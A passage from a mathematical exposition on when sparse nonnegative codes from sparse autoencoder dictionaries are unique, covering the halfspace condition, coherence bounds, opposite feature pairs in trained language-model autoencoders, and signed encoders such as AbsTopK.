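There is a short proof using null vectors. Let v be a nonzero null vector of U, and let ‖v‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The inner product of uᵢ with Uv is zero, so

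vᵢ‖uᵢ‖² = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩.

Dividing by ‖uᵢ‖² shows that |vᵢ| is at most σ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|), which rearranges to

|vᵢ| ≤ ‖v‖₁ · σ/(1 + σ).

Each entry accounts for at most this share of the total, so k entries together account for at most k times this share. That is less than half the total when k is below the theorem's bound.

The halfspace condition completes the proof. A null vector v of U is a signed code for the zero activation, so its entries sum to ⟨w, 0⟩ = 0. Its negative entries therefore make up exactly half of its total absolute value. Any k entries make up less than half, so v has more than k negative entries, and U passes the test for property C. The null vectors of D have the same signs as those of U, so D passes too.

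Bruckstein and colleagues derived uniqueness less directly, by first extending the theory of L1 minimization to columns of arbitrary length and to a family of concave penalties.

The bound is exact for the four square-corner directions, such as (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1). Here we can take w = (0, 0, 1), and no rescaling is needed. The squared lengths are all 3 and the inner products are 1 or −1, so σ is 1/3 and the theorem covers every k below 2. Property C holds at k = 1 and fails at k = 2.

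### What fails without the condition

The first half of the proof, which limits the share of any k entries, does not use the halfspace condition. By itself, it shows that minimum-sum decoding recovers a sufficiently sparse code. Suppose we move from a k-sparse nonnegative code z to another nonnegative code z + v. Weights can decrease only on the support of z, where the changes make up less than half of ‖v‖₁. All the other changes are increases and make up more than half, so the sum of the weights increases. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review the corresponding result for signed codes.

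Without the condition, the entries of a null vector need not add up to zero. For example, three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another, the first of them (1, 0), have coherence 1/2, so the bound is 1.5 and k = 1 qualifies. Their null vector is (1, 1, 1). Each entry makes up a third of the total, as the first half of the proof allows, but none is negative. The activation (1, 0) therefore has the codes (1 + t, t, t) for every t ≥ 0. Their weights sum to 1 + 3t, so minimum-sum decoding returns (1, 0, 0). Nonnegative least squares can return any of these codes, since they all have zero error. So for a dictionary that fails the condition, the decoder has to favour sparse codes or small weights explicitly.

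### Why the theorem needs one-sided coherence

Ramamurthy and colleagues also claim a stronger theorem, with the ordinary coherence of D in place of σ. *The Lawson-Hanson Algorithm with Deviation Maximization* (2021) states the same bound. The theorem fails for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 in the plane. They satisfy the halfspace condition and their coherence is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the bound is about 1.2 and would guarantee uniqueness at k = 1. But the third direction is an activation with two nonnegative codes, (0, 0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2, 0).

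The error is that Ramamurthy and colleagues assume in their proof that rescaling the corners of a polytope preserves its faces. In this example, the point (1, 1)/√2 lies beyond the segment joining the other two directions, so it is a corner of the polytope that the three directions form with the origin. Rescaling with w = (1, 1) moves it to (0.5, 0.5), which is on the segment and so is no longer a corner. The one-sided coherence after rescaling is 1, so the correct theorem covers only k = 0.

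### Improving the bound by conditioning

The value of σ depends on choices that do not affect the codes. One is w, which determines the rescaling. We can also multiply both y and D by any invertible matrix, which changes the angles between directions but leaves the same codes as solutions. Elad and colleagues describe a conditioning stage that uses this kind of freedom to lower the coherence and strengthen the guarantee.

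The gain can be large when the directions share a large component. Suppose each rescaled direction uⱼ is the sum of a shared unit vector g and its own unit vector fⱼ perpendicular to g. Let the largest absolute inner product between two different fⱼ be 0.1, with at least one pair at +0.1. Then the largest inner product between two different uⱼ is 1.1, and each uⱼ has squared length 2, so σ is 0.55 and the theorem covers only one active feature. Shrinking the component along g to a tenth of its length lowers σ to about 0.109, and the theorem then covers five.

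The Welch bound still applies after conditioning, so for 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions the theorem covers at most 33 active features, the number that coherence guarantees for signed codes. Its advantage is that it rules out all other nonnegative codes, dense as well as sparse. Wang and colleagues note that the number of active features the theorem covers grows only with the square root of the problem size.

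### Random directions rarely share a halfspace

How likely is the condition to hold by chance? Donoho and Tanner (2008), in *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications*, base much of their analysis on an exact answer that Wendel found in 1962. Draw m directions independently in d dimensions from a distribution that gives each direction and its opposite the same probability, and suppose that any d of them are linearly independent. The probability that all m lie in one halfspace is

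P(d, m) = 2^(−(m−1)) · [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, d−1)],

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. This is also the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

The formula comes from counting regions of space. If the m lines along which the directions lie are fixed, and a separate fair coin flip decides which way each direction points, there are 2^m equally likely outcomes. An outcome satisfies the condition if some w lies on the side each direction points toward, for all m hyperplanes perpendicular to the lines. Each successful outcome therefore corresponds to one of the regions these hyperplanes cut space into.

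Let R(m, d) be the number of regions. When we add the last hyperplane, the other m − 1 divide it into R(m − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits an old region in two. Hence

R(m, d) = R(m − 1, d) + R(m − 1, d − 1).

The solution is twice the sum of binomial coefficients in Wendel's formula, and dividing by 2^m gives the probability.

For 12 directions in three dimensions, the sum is 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 and the probability is 67/2048, or about 3%. With twice as many directions as dimensions, the probability is exactly one half, because in 2d − 1 tosses either heads or tails, but not both, must come up at most d − 1 times, and each is equally likely to do so.

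In high dimensions the probability changes abruptly around m = 2d. The following values are for d = 2,304.

| Directions m | Expansion factor m/d | Probability of sharing a halfspace |
|---|---|---|
| 4,400 | 1.91 | about 99.9% |
| 4,608 | 2 | exactly 50% |
| 5,000 | 2.17 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 16,384 | 7.11 | about 10⁻²⁰⁴⁵ |

Sparse autoencoders commonly have expansion factors of 16 or more, so if their directions were random and symmetric, the condition would essentially never hold. But training does not draw directions at random, so whether a trained dictionary satisfies the condition has to be tested empirically.

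### Dictionaries that satisfy the condition by construction

If no entry of D is negative and no column is all zeros, the vector of all ones has a positive inner product with every column. Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008) prove their uniqueness result for this case in *Sparse non-negative solution of a linear system of equations is unique*. Wang and colleagues study matrices of zeros and ones, which arise when engineers infer properties of individual network links from totals measured along routes. An entry is 1 if the link is on the route and 0 otherwise.

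The first case is a random matrix whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability, with an additional row of ones. For any fixed ratio of dimensions to features, however small, there is a constant γ > 0 such that, with probability approaching one as the dictionary grows, every nonnegative code with fewer than γm active features is the only nonnegative code for its input. The allowed number of active features is proportional to the size of the dictionary, whereas the coherence bound allowed only a number proportional to its square root. The theorem does not give a value for γ.

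The proof again shows that a few entries of a null vector cannot account for half of its total absolute value. If we double each random row and subtract the row of ones, the entries become +1 or −1, and random matrices of this kind are known to limit the share that any small set of entries can hold in a null vector. The columns of the original matrix all have nearly the same sum, so the null vector's positive and negative entries must have totals of nearly equal size. Random ±1 directions without a row of ones would usually fail the halfspace condition at these expansion factors.

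Their second result covers expander matrices and gives an explicit constant. Suppose every column has exactly r ones, and a feature touches the coordinates where its column has a one. A set of s features touches at most rs different coordinates, and fewer if the features overlap. The matrix is an (α, δ) expander if every set of s ≤ αm features touches at least δrs different coordinates. Wang and colleagues prove that if δ exceeds (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, then for any nonnegative code with at most αm/(1 + δ) active features, no other nonnegative code produces the same vector.

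To prove this, suppose that a null vector v has only s negative entries, where s is at most αm/(1 + δ). If a feature with a positive entry touches a coordinate, one with a negative entry must touch it too, or the coordinate could not sum to zero. The reverse also holds, so the two groups touch the same set of coordinates. By the expander property, this set has at least δrs members. Each feature touches only r coordinates, so there must be at least δs positive entries. Ignoring rounding, we can therefore pick (1 + δ)s features from the two groups together. By the expander property, these features touch at least δ(1 + δ)rs coordinates, which is more than rs because δ(1 + δ) is greater than 1 for δ above 0.618. But the s features with negative entries touch at most rs coordinates, and the features with positive entries touch no others, which is a contradiction. The same argument applied to −v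 shows that there are also enough positive entries.

Expanders with a fixed number of ones per column exist for any number of dimensions and features, and they can be generated from random graphs. A high expansion factor therefore does not by itself prevent a sparse code from being the only nonnegative one.

### Adding a row of ones

Donoho and Tanner show that appending a row of ones to a random Gaussian matrix with d − 1 rows and m columns can make sparse nonnegative codes unique. When m is well above 2d, almost no nonnegative code is unique without the new row. With it, every sufficiently sparse nonnegative code is unique with high probability, and the number of active features allowed is proportional to d. They also plot d/m against k/d on a unit square. In the limit of large dictionaries, nearly all nonnegative k-sparse codes are unique in about 31% of the square without the row and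 about 56% with it.

The added row forces the entries of any null vector of the larger matrix to sum to zero, which rules out every nonzero nonnegative null vector. It also gives uniqueness a simple geometric meaning. A nonnegative code whose weights sum to 1 expresses a point in the convex hull of the original columns as a weighted average of those columns. The code is unique exactly when no other weighted average of the columns gives the same point.

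For example, the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) form two antipodal pairs. With these directions, the activation (3, 0) has the nonnegative codes (3, 0, 0, 0), (5, 0, 2, 0) and infinitely many others. Appending a row of ones turns the directions into the four corners of a square at height one, and property C holds for these corners at k = 1. If we know the weights add to 3, the only nonnegative code is (3, 0, 0, 0).

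Sparsity is still needed when the total is known. For example, if the total is 5, then (4, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0, 1) are both possible codes.

Donoho and Tanner also describe an explicit dictionary whose rows are sampled sine and cosine waves of the lowest frequencies, including a row of ones for frequency zero. For odd d, any nonnegative code with at most (d − 1)/2 active features is the only nonnegative code for its activation. No dictionary with more directions than dimensions can guarantee this for a larger number of active features. In their experiments, uniqueness failed drastically without the row of ones. It in fact fails completely, because each remaining wave sums to zero over its full cycle, so the vector of all ones is a null vector and no activation has a unique nonnegative code.

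Donoho and Tanner point out that when the sparse code is the only nonnegative one, even minimizing the sum of squared weights returns it, although that objective normally favours spreading weight over many features.

For a sparse autoencoder, a row of ones would mean that each activation came with the total weight of its active features. A language model does not supply this total separately. Using the total from the encoder's own code would assume part of the answer, since a competing code might have a different total. The activation would already contain the total if every feature had the same positive component along some direction w, because ⟨w, y⟩ would then be proportional to the total. If the components were positive but unequal, ⟨w, y⟩ would give a weighted total, which is the halfspace condition again.

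The decoder bias b affects whether the halfspace condition can hold. If reconstruction is exact and the condition holds, ⟨w, x − b⟩ is positive for every activation x with at least one active feature, so b lies to one side of all these activations. If b equaled their average, the average of their codes would be a nonzero, nonnegative null vector, and the condition would fail.

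## Opposite directions in trained sparse autoencoders

If two features in a dictionary point in exactly opposite directions, the dictionary fails the halfspace condition, and no activation has a unique nonnegative code when that condition fails. Researchers have found many nearly opposite pairs in trained autoencoders, and some have responded by allowing negative weights.

### Testing a dictionary with a linear program

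A single linear program can do the work of the two described earlier. It looks for a vector w, with every entry between −1 and 1, that makes the number t as large as possible subject to

⟨w, dⱼ⟩ ≥ t for j = 1, …, m.

The largest t is never negative, since w = 0 allows t = 0. The condition holds exactly when the largest t is positive, and the corresponding w is a proof. Solvers also return a dual solution, which here is a list of nonnegative weights v that sum to 1. When the largest t is zero, Dv is zero too, so the features with positive weights in v can cancel one another.

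For the toy dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8), the program returns t = 1 with w = (1, 1). With d₃ reversed, it returns t = 0 and v ≈ (0.25, 0.33, 0.42), the null vector (0.6, 0.8, 1) scaled to sum to 1.

The size of t also matters. For any nonnegative weights v that sum to 1,

t ≤ ⟨w, Dv⟩ ≤ ‖Dv‖₁,

where ‖Dv‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Dv. The first inequality holds because ⟨w, Dv⟩ is a weighted average of the inner products ⟨w, dⱼ⟩, and the second because no entry of w is larger than 1 in size. At the optimum both are equalities. A tiny positive t therefore means that some mixture of features almost cancels. Adding this mixture to a code barely changes the reconstruction, so a dictionary that passes by a tiny margin is hardly better than one that fails.

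When a dictionary fails, a second linear program counts the affected features. It maximizes s₁ + … + sₘ subject to Dv = 0, with each sⱼ between 0 and 1 and no larger than vⱼ. Sums and positive multiples of nonnegative null vectors are also nonnegative null vectors, so the maximum is the number of features with a positive weight in at least one such vector. For any given activation, the weights of these features can be arbitrarily large, while the weights of all other features are bounded.

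Many trained dictionaries also contain dead features, which never activate. Their directions are still columns of D, so a per-input decoding method could use them. Removing them can make a failing dictionary pass the test but can never make a passing one fail, so the test is worth running with and without them.

### Why trained dictionaries probably fail

The studies of opposite features discussed below report cosine similarities between pairs of features, but not the result of this test, so we have to rely on indirect arguments. These suggest that trained dictionaries usually fail the test.

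Sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B model commonly have a dictionary of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions. A dictionary of that size with random directions would almost never pass, but one that departed slightly from randomness could. The component of a random direction along any fixed line is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02, in size, and the most negative of 16,384 such components is about −0.08. If training gave every direction an extra component of slightly more than 0.08 along one shared vector, the dictionary would probably pass.

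The decoder bias b makes such a large shared component t unlikely. If b equals the average reconstruction, the average code is a nonnegative null vector of the decoder. If b is only close to that average, the features weighted by the average code nearly cancel, so t must be small. For example, if 50 features with similar weights are active at a time, a shared component of 0.08 would put the average activation about half the typical length of y away from b.

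Training usually starts with b near the centre of the data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a standard recipe that initializes b at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Training can then move b, so we still need the linear program to determine whether a particular dictionary fails. But the average code is quick to compute, and if D maps it almost to zero, the dictionary fails or nearly fails.

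The bias b affects which dictionary D training produces, but it does not affect the test once the dictionary is fixed, because the linear program uses only the directions. Adding or subtracting b does not change which codes share an activation. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) point out in *AbsTopK* that the bias can be treated as an extra column whose weight is always 1. Two codes for the same activation both have a 1 in that entry, so their difference has a 0 there and is a null vector of D alone. Letting the bias weight vary would only add null vectors, so it could not turn a fail into a pass.

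### What an opposite pair hides

Suppose two features have directions d and −d and weights 3 and 1 in the model. The activation is 3d − d = 2d. Its nonnegative codes are (2 + t, t) for every t ≥ 0, including the true code, (3, 1). Minimum-sum decoding returns (2, 0), which is also the sparsest code.

Minimum-sum decoding lowers both weights by the smaller of the two, so it recovers them correctly only if the two features are never active together. If both had a weight of 3, the activation would be zero and both features would be missing from the code. No other decoding method can recover the two weights from the activation, because the activation depends only on their difference.

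Two nearly opposite directions can still satisfy the halfspace condition. If unit-length directions d₁ and d₂ have inner product c, then w = d₁ + d₂ has inner product 1 + c with each of them, which is positive unless c = −1. If these are the only two features, the activation 3d₁ + d₂ also determines both weights. But when c = −0.99, approximating this activation as 2.01d₁ gives a squared error of only 0.5% of its squared length. By comparison, a TopK autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained on the small language model Pythia-160M had a squared error of 0.166 on inputs scaled to length one.

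Several nearly opposite pairs can fail the condition together even if each pair would pass alone. For example, the pair (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) passes only if the second entry of w is positive, while the pair (1, −0.2) and (−1, −0.2) passes only if that entry is negative. No two of these four directions are exactly opposite, but (2, 2, 1, 1) is a null vector.

### Opposite features in toy models

Elhage and colleagues (2022) found opposite pairs in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of how networks store more features than they have dimensions. They trained small networks to compress sparse, nonnegative features into fewer dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only two features, at right angles, when the features were often active. When the features were sparser, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and when they were sparser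 still, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. The pentagon also fails the halfspace condition, since its five directions sum to zero.

Representing two features in opposite directions adds little error in such a network. When one feature is active, the network's estimate of the other is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The two interfere badly only when both are active, which is rare if the features are sparse and independent. The features in an opposite pair therefore need not have related meanings.

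An autoencoder trained on a toy model may miss one of two opposite features. In two autoencoders examined in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), five learned directions each matched two opposite features of the underlying model. One of these directions matched feature 0 and was active whenever that feature was present. Its cosine with feature 5 was −0.9998, and it was never active for that feature. A comparison that ignores sign would count both features as recovered, even though a nonnegative code cannot use this direction to represent feature 5. Here the dictionary lacks a feature, which is a different problem from having several codes for one activation.

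### Opposite features in language models

The most direct evidence from language models comes from Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They studied "dense" features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in public JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature i, they computed an antipodality score,

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ),

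where eᵢ is the encoder's weight vector for the feature. The score is close to 1 if some other feature has nearly the opposite encoder vector and nearly the opposite decoder direction. Two near-duplicates would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues checked that the score approaches 1 only when both cosines are close to −1.

Most dense features scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. For an opposite pair, a score above 0.9 means the cosine between the two decoder directions is between −0.9 and −1. The same pattern appeared in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, so it doesn't depend on one type of encoder.

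To test whether dense features are an artifact of training, they removed the subspace spanned by these features from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other features did not have this effect. The dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the activations, which the autoencoder represents with two opposite features per line. Some dense features also align with the decoder bias, which in effect lets the code adjust the size of the bias.

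*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers an explanation for why the autoencoder splits a line into two opposite features. In a simplified setting, the best nonnegative autoencoder uses two opposite features for a dense variable, but only one for a variable that is zero more than half the time. The paper also reports that the dense pairs disappear when the autoencoder can use negative weights.

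These pairs make up only a small part of a dictionary. In the layer-25 autoencoder, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense features that promote or suppress tokens starting with a particular letter. These were 20% of the dense features, so about 100 of the 16,384 features are dense, and they can form at most about 50 separate pairs. Each pair forces w to be nearly perpendicular to one line, so 50 pairs still leave w free to vary in more than 2,200 dimensions. If a trained dictionary fails the halfspace test, the spread of all its directions is therefore a more likely cause than the dense pairs alone.

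### How coherent trained dictionaries are

A single pair of nearly opposite directions makes the coherence guarantees almost useless. Coherence uses absolute values, so a cosine of −0.9 counts as 0.9, and the bound (1 + 1/μ)/2 then covers only codes with one active feature. Near-duplicate directions have the same effect. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measured the cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour and found values well above those for random directions. In some autoencoders, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97.

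Average overlap is less extreme and depends on how the autoencoder was trained. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) measures overlap as the average absolute cosine over all pairs of features. In toy models, this average was lowest when the autoencoder's number of active features matched the true number, because a mismatch led the autoencoder to mix several true features into one direction.

Nelson and colleagues measured overlap among features that compete to explain the same activation. Their autoencoders for Pythia-160M had 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. For each activation, they took the 80 features with the largest raw scores in absolute value and calculated

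R = (sum of ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩² over all ordered pairs i ≠ j) / 80.

R is the average squared distance from 1 of the eigenvalues of the 80-by-80 matrix of inner products, so it would be zero if the directions were perpendicular. For random directions, it would be about 79/768, or 0.103. For the TopK autoencoder, R was 0.183, which corresponds to a typical inner product of 0.048, compared with 0.036 for random directions. The candidate features for an activation therefore overlap only moderately more than random directions, even though the maximum overlap in a dictionary can be close to 1.

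An autoencoder of the same size with signed weights also scored 0.183, so allowing negative weights did not reduce typical overlap. Adding a training penalty on R lowered the score to 0.114.

### Signed codes as nonnegative codes

The doubled dictionary [D, −D] from the second hardness proof turns any signed code over m directions into a nonnegative code over 2m directions, with the same number of active features. If z⁺ holds the positive weights of z and z⁻ the absolute values of its negative weights, then

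Dz = Dz⁺ − Dz⁻ = [D, −D](z⁺, z⁻).

The sum of the nonnegative weights equals the sum of the absolute values of the signed weights. Conversely, a nonnegative code (p, q) over [D, −D] gives the signed code p − q. This conversion loses information only if the code uses a direction and its opposite together. Sparsest codes and minimum-sum codes never use both, because subtracting the smaller weight from each would leave fewer nonzero weights and a smaller sum.

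The doubled dictionary [D, −D] fails the halfspace condition, so signed codes cannot have property C. It also fails property B at k = 2, because a direction and its opposite, each with weight 1, sum to zero. But if we exclude codes that use both members of a pair, uniqueness among nonnegative k-sparse codes over [D, −D] is equivalent to property A for D. In a large generic dictionary, properties A and B hold up to the same k, so allowing signed weights loses only property C, which trained nonnegative dictionaries probably lack already.

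AbsTopK, the signed encoder that Zhu and colleagues propose, keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. Applying it to a list of scores u is equivalent to applying ordinary TopK to the list (u, −u). A signed autoencoder with m features is thus a nonnegative one with 2m features in which every feature has an exact opposite. A fair comparison therefore gives the nonnegative autoencoder twice as many features as the signed one. An unrestricted nonnegative autoencoder of that size can do everything the signed one can, so if the signed one performs better, the reason must lie in training.

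*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with synthetic data generated from 128 signed axes in 512 dimensions, each active 5% of the time. A nonnegative autoencoder with 128 features had a mean squared error of 0.01298. Doubling its width to 256 features reduced the error to 0.00996, the same as that of a signed autoencoder with 128 features.

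### Results for AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues argue that nonnegativity splits concepts that naturally have two sides. In one example, a single AbsTopK feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. All the autoencoders had an expansion factor of 16, so AbsTopK effectively had twice as many directions available. The number of active features was about a tenth of the model's dimensions, or 256 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 50 or 100 in Qwen-Scope.

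AbsTopK reconstructed activations more accurately in most settings. Across eight layers and six downstream tests, it had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B it won all six, though some margins were small. On sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can identify a known concept, it scored 0.83 and TopK scored 0.82.

AbsTopK's most consistent wins were on two tests that remove selected features and measure the effect on classifiers. Spurious correlation removal tests whether this stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when predicting profession. AbsTopK scored 0.35 on this test in the same Qwen layer, against 0.26 for TopK. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing one concept's features leaves classifiers for other concepts unaffected. Wieciech and colleagues used neither test because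 a 2026 audit had questioned the reliability of both.

Nelson and colleagues got different results with a different training recipe. On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK had a higher reconstruction error than TopK (0.177 against 0.166) and a lower score on spurious correlation removal (0.330 against 0.381). They note that the removal test may favour TopK because the test sets weights to zero, and when weights are nonnegative, zero clearly means that a concept is absent. AbsTopK also had a higher reconstruction error on the vision model DINOv2.

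But AbsTopK's codes for Pythia-160M were more reproducible than TopK's. Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders from different random starts, matched their features and compared which were active on the same inputs. They measured overlap as the number of shared active features divided by the number active in either code. It was 0.63 for AbsTopK and 0.40 for TopK. On DINOv2 the overlaps were almost the same, at 0.524 and 0.519, so the advantage may depend on the model.

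### Results for the sign-aware gated autoencoder

Wieciech and colleagues built their signed design on the Gated autoencoder, which uses one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to set its weight. This lets the sparsity penalty act on the first without shrinking the second. In the signed version, feature i starts from the projection

tᵢ = ⟨dᵢ, x − b⟩

and a gate score αᵢtᵢ + βᵢ. The weight is positive if the gate score is above an upper threshold, negative if it is below a lower one, and zero in between. Both signs use the same decoder direction.

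They tested it on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, with three training runs per setting. The table compares a signed autoencoder with 16,384 features to nonnegative Gated autoencoders with 32,768 or 16,384 features, at about 64 active features. Each entry is the signed autoencoder's value minus the Gated autoencoder's. R² is the share of variance explained, and the dead fraction is the share of features that are never active.

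| Model and site | R², vs 32,768 | Dead fraction, vs 32,768 | R², vs 16,384 | Dead fraction, vs 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | −0.735 | +0.017 | −0.476 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −0.349 | −0.008 | −0.262 |
| Pythia-1B, residual | +0.0005 | −0.543 | +0.0001 | −0.019 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | −0.820 | +0.013 | −0.518 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −0.622 | −0.006 | −0.568 |
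| SmolLM3-3B, residual | −0.001 | −0.413 | −0.002 | +0.102 |

The signed autoencoder explained more variance than the wider baseline on MLP outputs, slightly less on attention outputs and about the same on the residual stream. Two gated features with opposite directions can reproduce one signed feature exactly, so the signed autoencoder's advantage is not due to greater expressive power. Dead features are a likelier explanation. On Pythia-1B's MLP outputs, about 74% of the wider baseline's features were dead, which left roughly 8,600 in use, while nearly all 16,384 signed features were active at least sometimes.

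Signed weights do not guarantee better reconstruction, however. At the same site, with 32,768 features each, AbsTopK had an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.71 for the nonnegative Gated autoencoder and 0.74 for the signed gated version. AbsTopK also used a different encoder, so the sign is not the only difference. On SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, the signed gated autoencoder with 32,768 features became unstable in training, and its R² fell to about zero. Resetting the thresholds of dead features during training prevented this.

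Signed features can also save parameters. Suppose a fraction p of features form exact opposite pairs. Merging each pair reduces the number of features by a factor of 1 − p/2, but each signed feature needs three extra numbers, so the total falls if

(1 − p/2)(d + 3) < d, or p > 6/(d + 3).

With 2,048 dimensions, this requires only 0.29% of features to be in pairs. The saving in parameters gives no evidence about whether the two signs of a feature have related meanings.

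### Two ends of one scale, or two unrelated concepts

Whether an opposite pair hides information depends on what its directions represent. If d and −d are two ends of one scale, such as high and low confidence, only the net value matters, so a single signed weight of +2 is a more natural description than weights of 3 on d and 1 on −d. If the directions represent unrelated concepts, 3 and 1 may be the true weights. Neither a signed nor a nonnegative code can recover them, but a nonnegative code at least gives each concept its own feature and label.

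Some of the dense pairs look like two ends of one scale. Sun and colleagues found a pair whose combined activity closely tracks the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of its uncertainty. Another pair reconstructs most of the direction in which activations vary most. The meaning of a third pair depended on the text. In one text, one feature was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, the two features tracked healthcare and a press conference. Such a pair may distinguish the current topic from another one without either feature having a fixed meaning.

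Most signed features do not have two obviously opposite meanings, though. Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 features that were active with both signs and asked two language models to judge them. The judges saw 12 unlabeled passages for each sign and described each set before classifying how the two were related. Among the 135 features on which the judges agreed, only two had clearly opposite meanings, and the estimated share with unrelated meanings was 64%. That share was almost the same for randomly paired features (65%). It was 59% for AbsTopK features and 63% for nearly opposite pairs in nonnegative Gated autoencoders, so the nonnegative pairs were no easier to read as opposites.

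The judges were not very reliable, recognizing a relation only 75% of the time when both sets of passages came from the same sign of the same feature. Even so, the results suggest that training often puts unrelated concepts on the same line, as in the toy models. Wieciech and colleagues point out that the training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, so it does not favor pairs that people would see as opposites.

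It can do this with little reconstruction error only if the concepts' directions are already close to opposite. Suppose two concepts are equally common, never occur together, and have unit-length directions with inner product c ≤ 0. The best single line for both loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length, which is zero for exactly opposite directions and one half for perpendicular ones.

Wieciech and colleagues also tested what signed features do inside the model by pushing a feature's weight to strongly positive and strongly negative values and comparing the resulting changes in next-token log-probabilities. A score of 1 means the two changes were exact mirror images. Signed gated features averaged 0.83. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, meaning that pushing them either way had similar effects. Nearly opposite pairs in Gated autoencoders scored between −0.38 and −0.71.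 If those pairs had been exactly opposite, raising one feature would have been the same edit as lowering the other, so the low scores suggest they were only loosely opposite. A signed feature can therefore work as a two-way control even when the judges could not name related meanings for its two signs.

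## Which sets of features form a face

Properties A, B and C must hold for every k-sparse code, so they fail if even one set of features violates them. For a single activation, we only need to know whether the features in one given code could be exchanged for others. This depends on the dictionary's geometry and on which features are active, and we can check it with a linear program.

### Faces of the cone

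The dictionary maps the nonnegative codes onto the cone generated by its directions. A face of this cone is the set of points where the cone touches a hyperplane through the origin, with the rest of the cone strictly on one side. In three dimensions, for example, the positive coordinate axes generate the octant where no coordinate is negative. Apart from the origin, its faces are the three positive axes and the three quarter-planes between them.

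Donoho and Tanner show that a nonnegative code with k active features is the only nonnegative code for its activation exactly when the directions of those features generate a k-dimensional face, which requires the directions to be linearly independent. The face must also contain no other feature direction. Donoho and Tanner's lemma omits this requirement, which matters if the dictionary contains duplicates. When two features share a direction, that direction can be an edge of the cone, but weight can move from one feature to the other without changing the activation.

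All of this can be written as a condition on a vector w. If S is the support of the code, we need linearly independent directions in S and a w such that

⟨w, dⱼ⟩ = 0 for j in S, and ⟨w, dⱼ⟩ > 0 for every other j.

Such a w is a certificate that the code is unique. Let z be a code with support S, and let z′ be any nonnegative code for the same activation y. Since y combines only directions in S, ⟨w, y⟩ is zero. The code z′ also produces y, so ⟨w, y⟩ equals the sum of the terms ⟨w, dⱼ⟩z′ⱼ over the features outside S. None of these terms is negative, so all of them are zero, and z′ uses only features in S. Since the directions in S are linearly independent, z′ has the same weights as z.

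If S has no certificate, the activation has a second nonnegative code. To prove this, take each direction outside S and subtract its component in the span of S. By Gordan's theorem, either some w has a positive inner product with every remainder, or some nonzero, nonnegative combination of the remainders is zero. In the first case, the part of w perpendicular to the span of S is a certificate. In the second, the same combination of the original directions lies in the span of S, which gives a null vector whose negative entries are all in S, and therefore a second nonnegative code.

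The condition doesn't depend on the sizes of the weights. If weights of 1 and 1 on two features are the only nonnegative code for the activation they produce, the same is true of weights of 0.001 and 1,000 on those features. A certificate for S also covers every subset of S, because the argument still works when some of the weights in S are zero. For the empty set, the certificate is the w from the halfspace condition.

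### Faces away from the origin

Minimum-sum decoding has fewer alternative codes to rule out, because only those with an equal or smaller sum matter. The relevant shape is the convex hull of the directions and the origin, which contains exactly the activations that nonnegative codes with a sum of at most 1 can produce.

We can scale a code so that its weights sum to 1. If its activation then lies strictly inside this hull, we can stretch the activation slightly outward without leaving the hull, so another code produces the original activation with a smaller sum. Minimum-sum decoding therefore recovers the code only if the activation lies on a face that does not contain the origin. Zhao credits Donoho and Tanner with the corresponding condition for a whole dictionary. A dictionary is "outwardly k-neighborly" if every k directions span a face of this kind, and minimum-sum decoding then recovers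 every nonnegative k-sparse code.

For a single support, Zhao proves that recovery requires linearly independent directions in S and a w such that

⟨w, dⱼ⟩ = 1 for j in S, and ⟨w, dⱼ⟩ < 1 for every other j,

and that these two conditions are also sufficient. Sufficiency takes one line. For any nonnegative code z′ that reproduces y,

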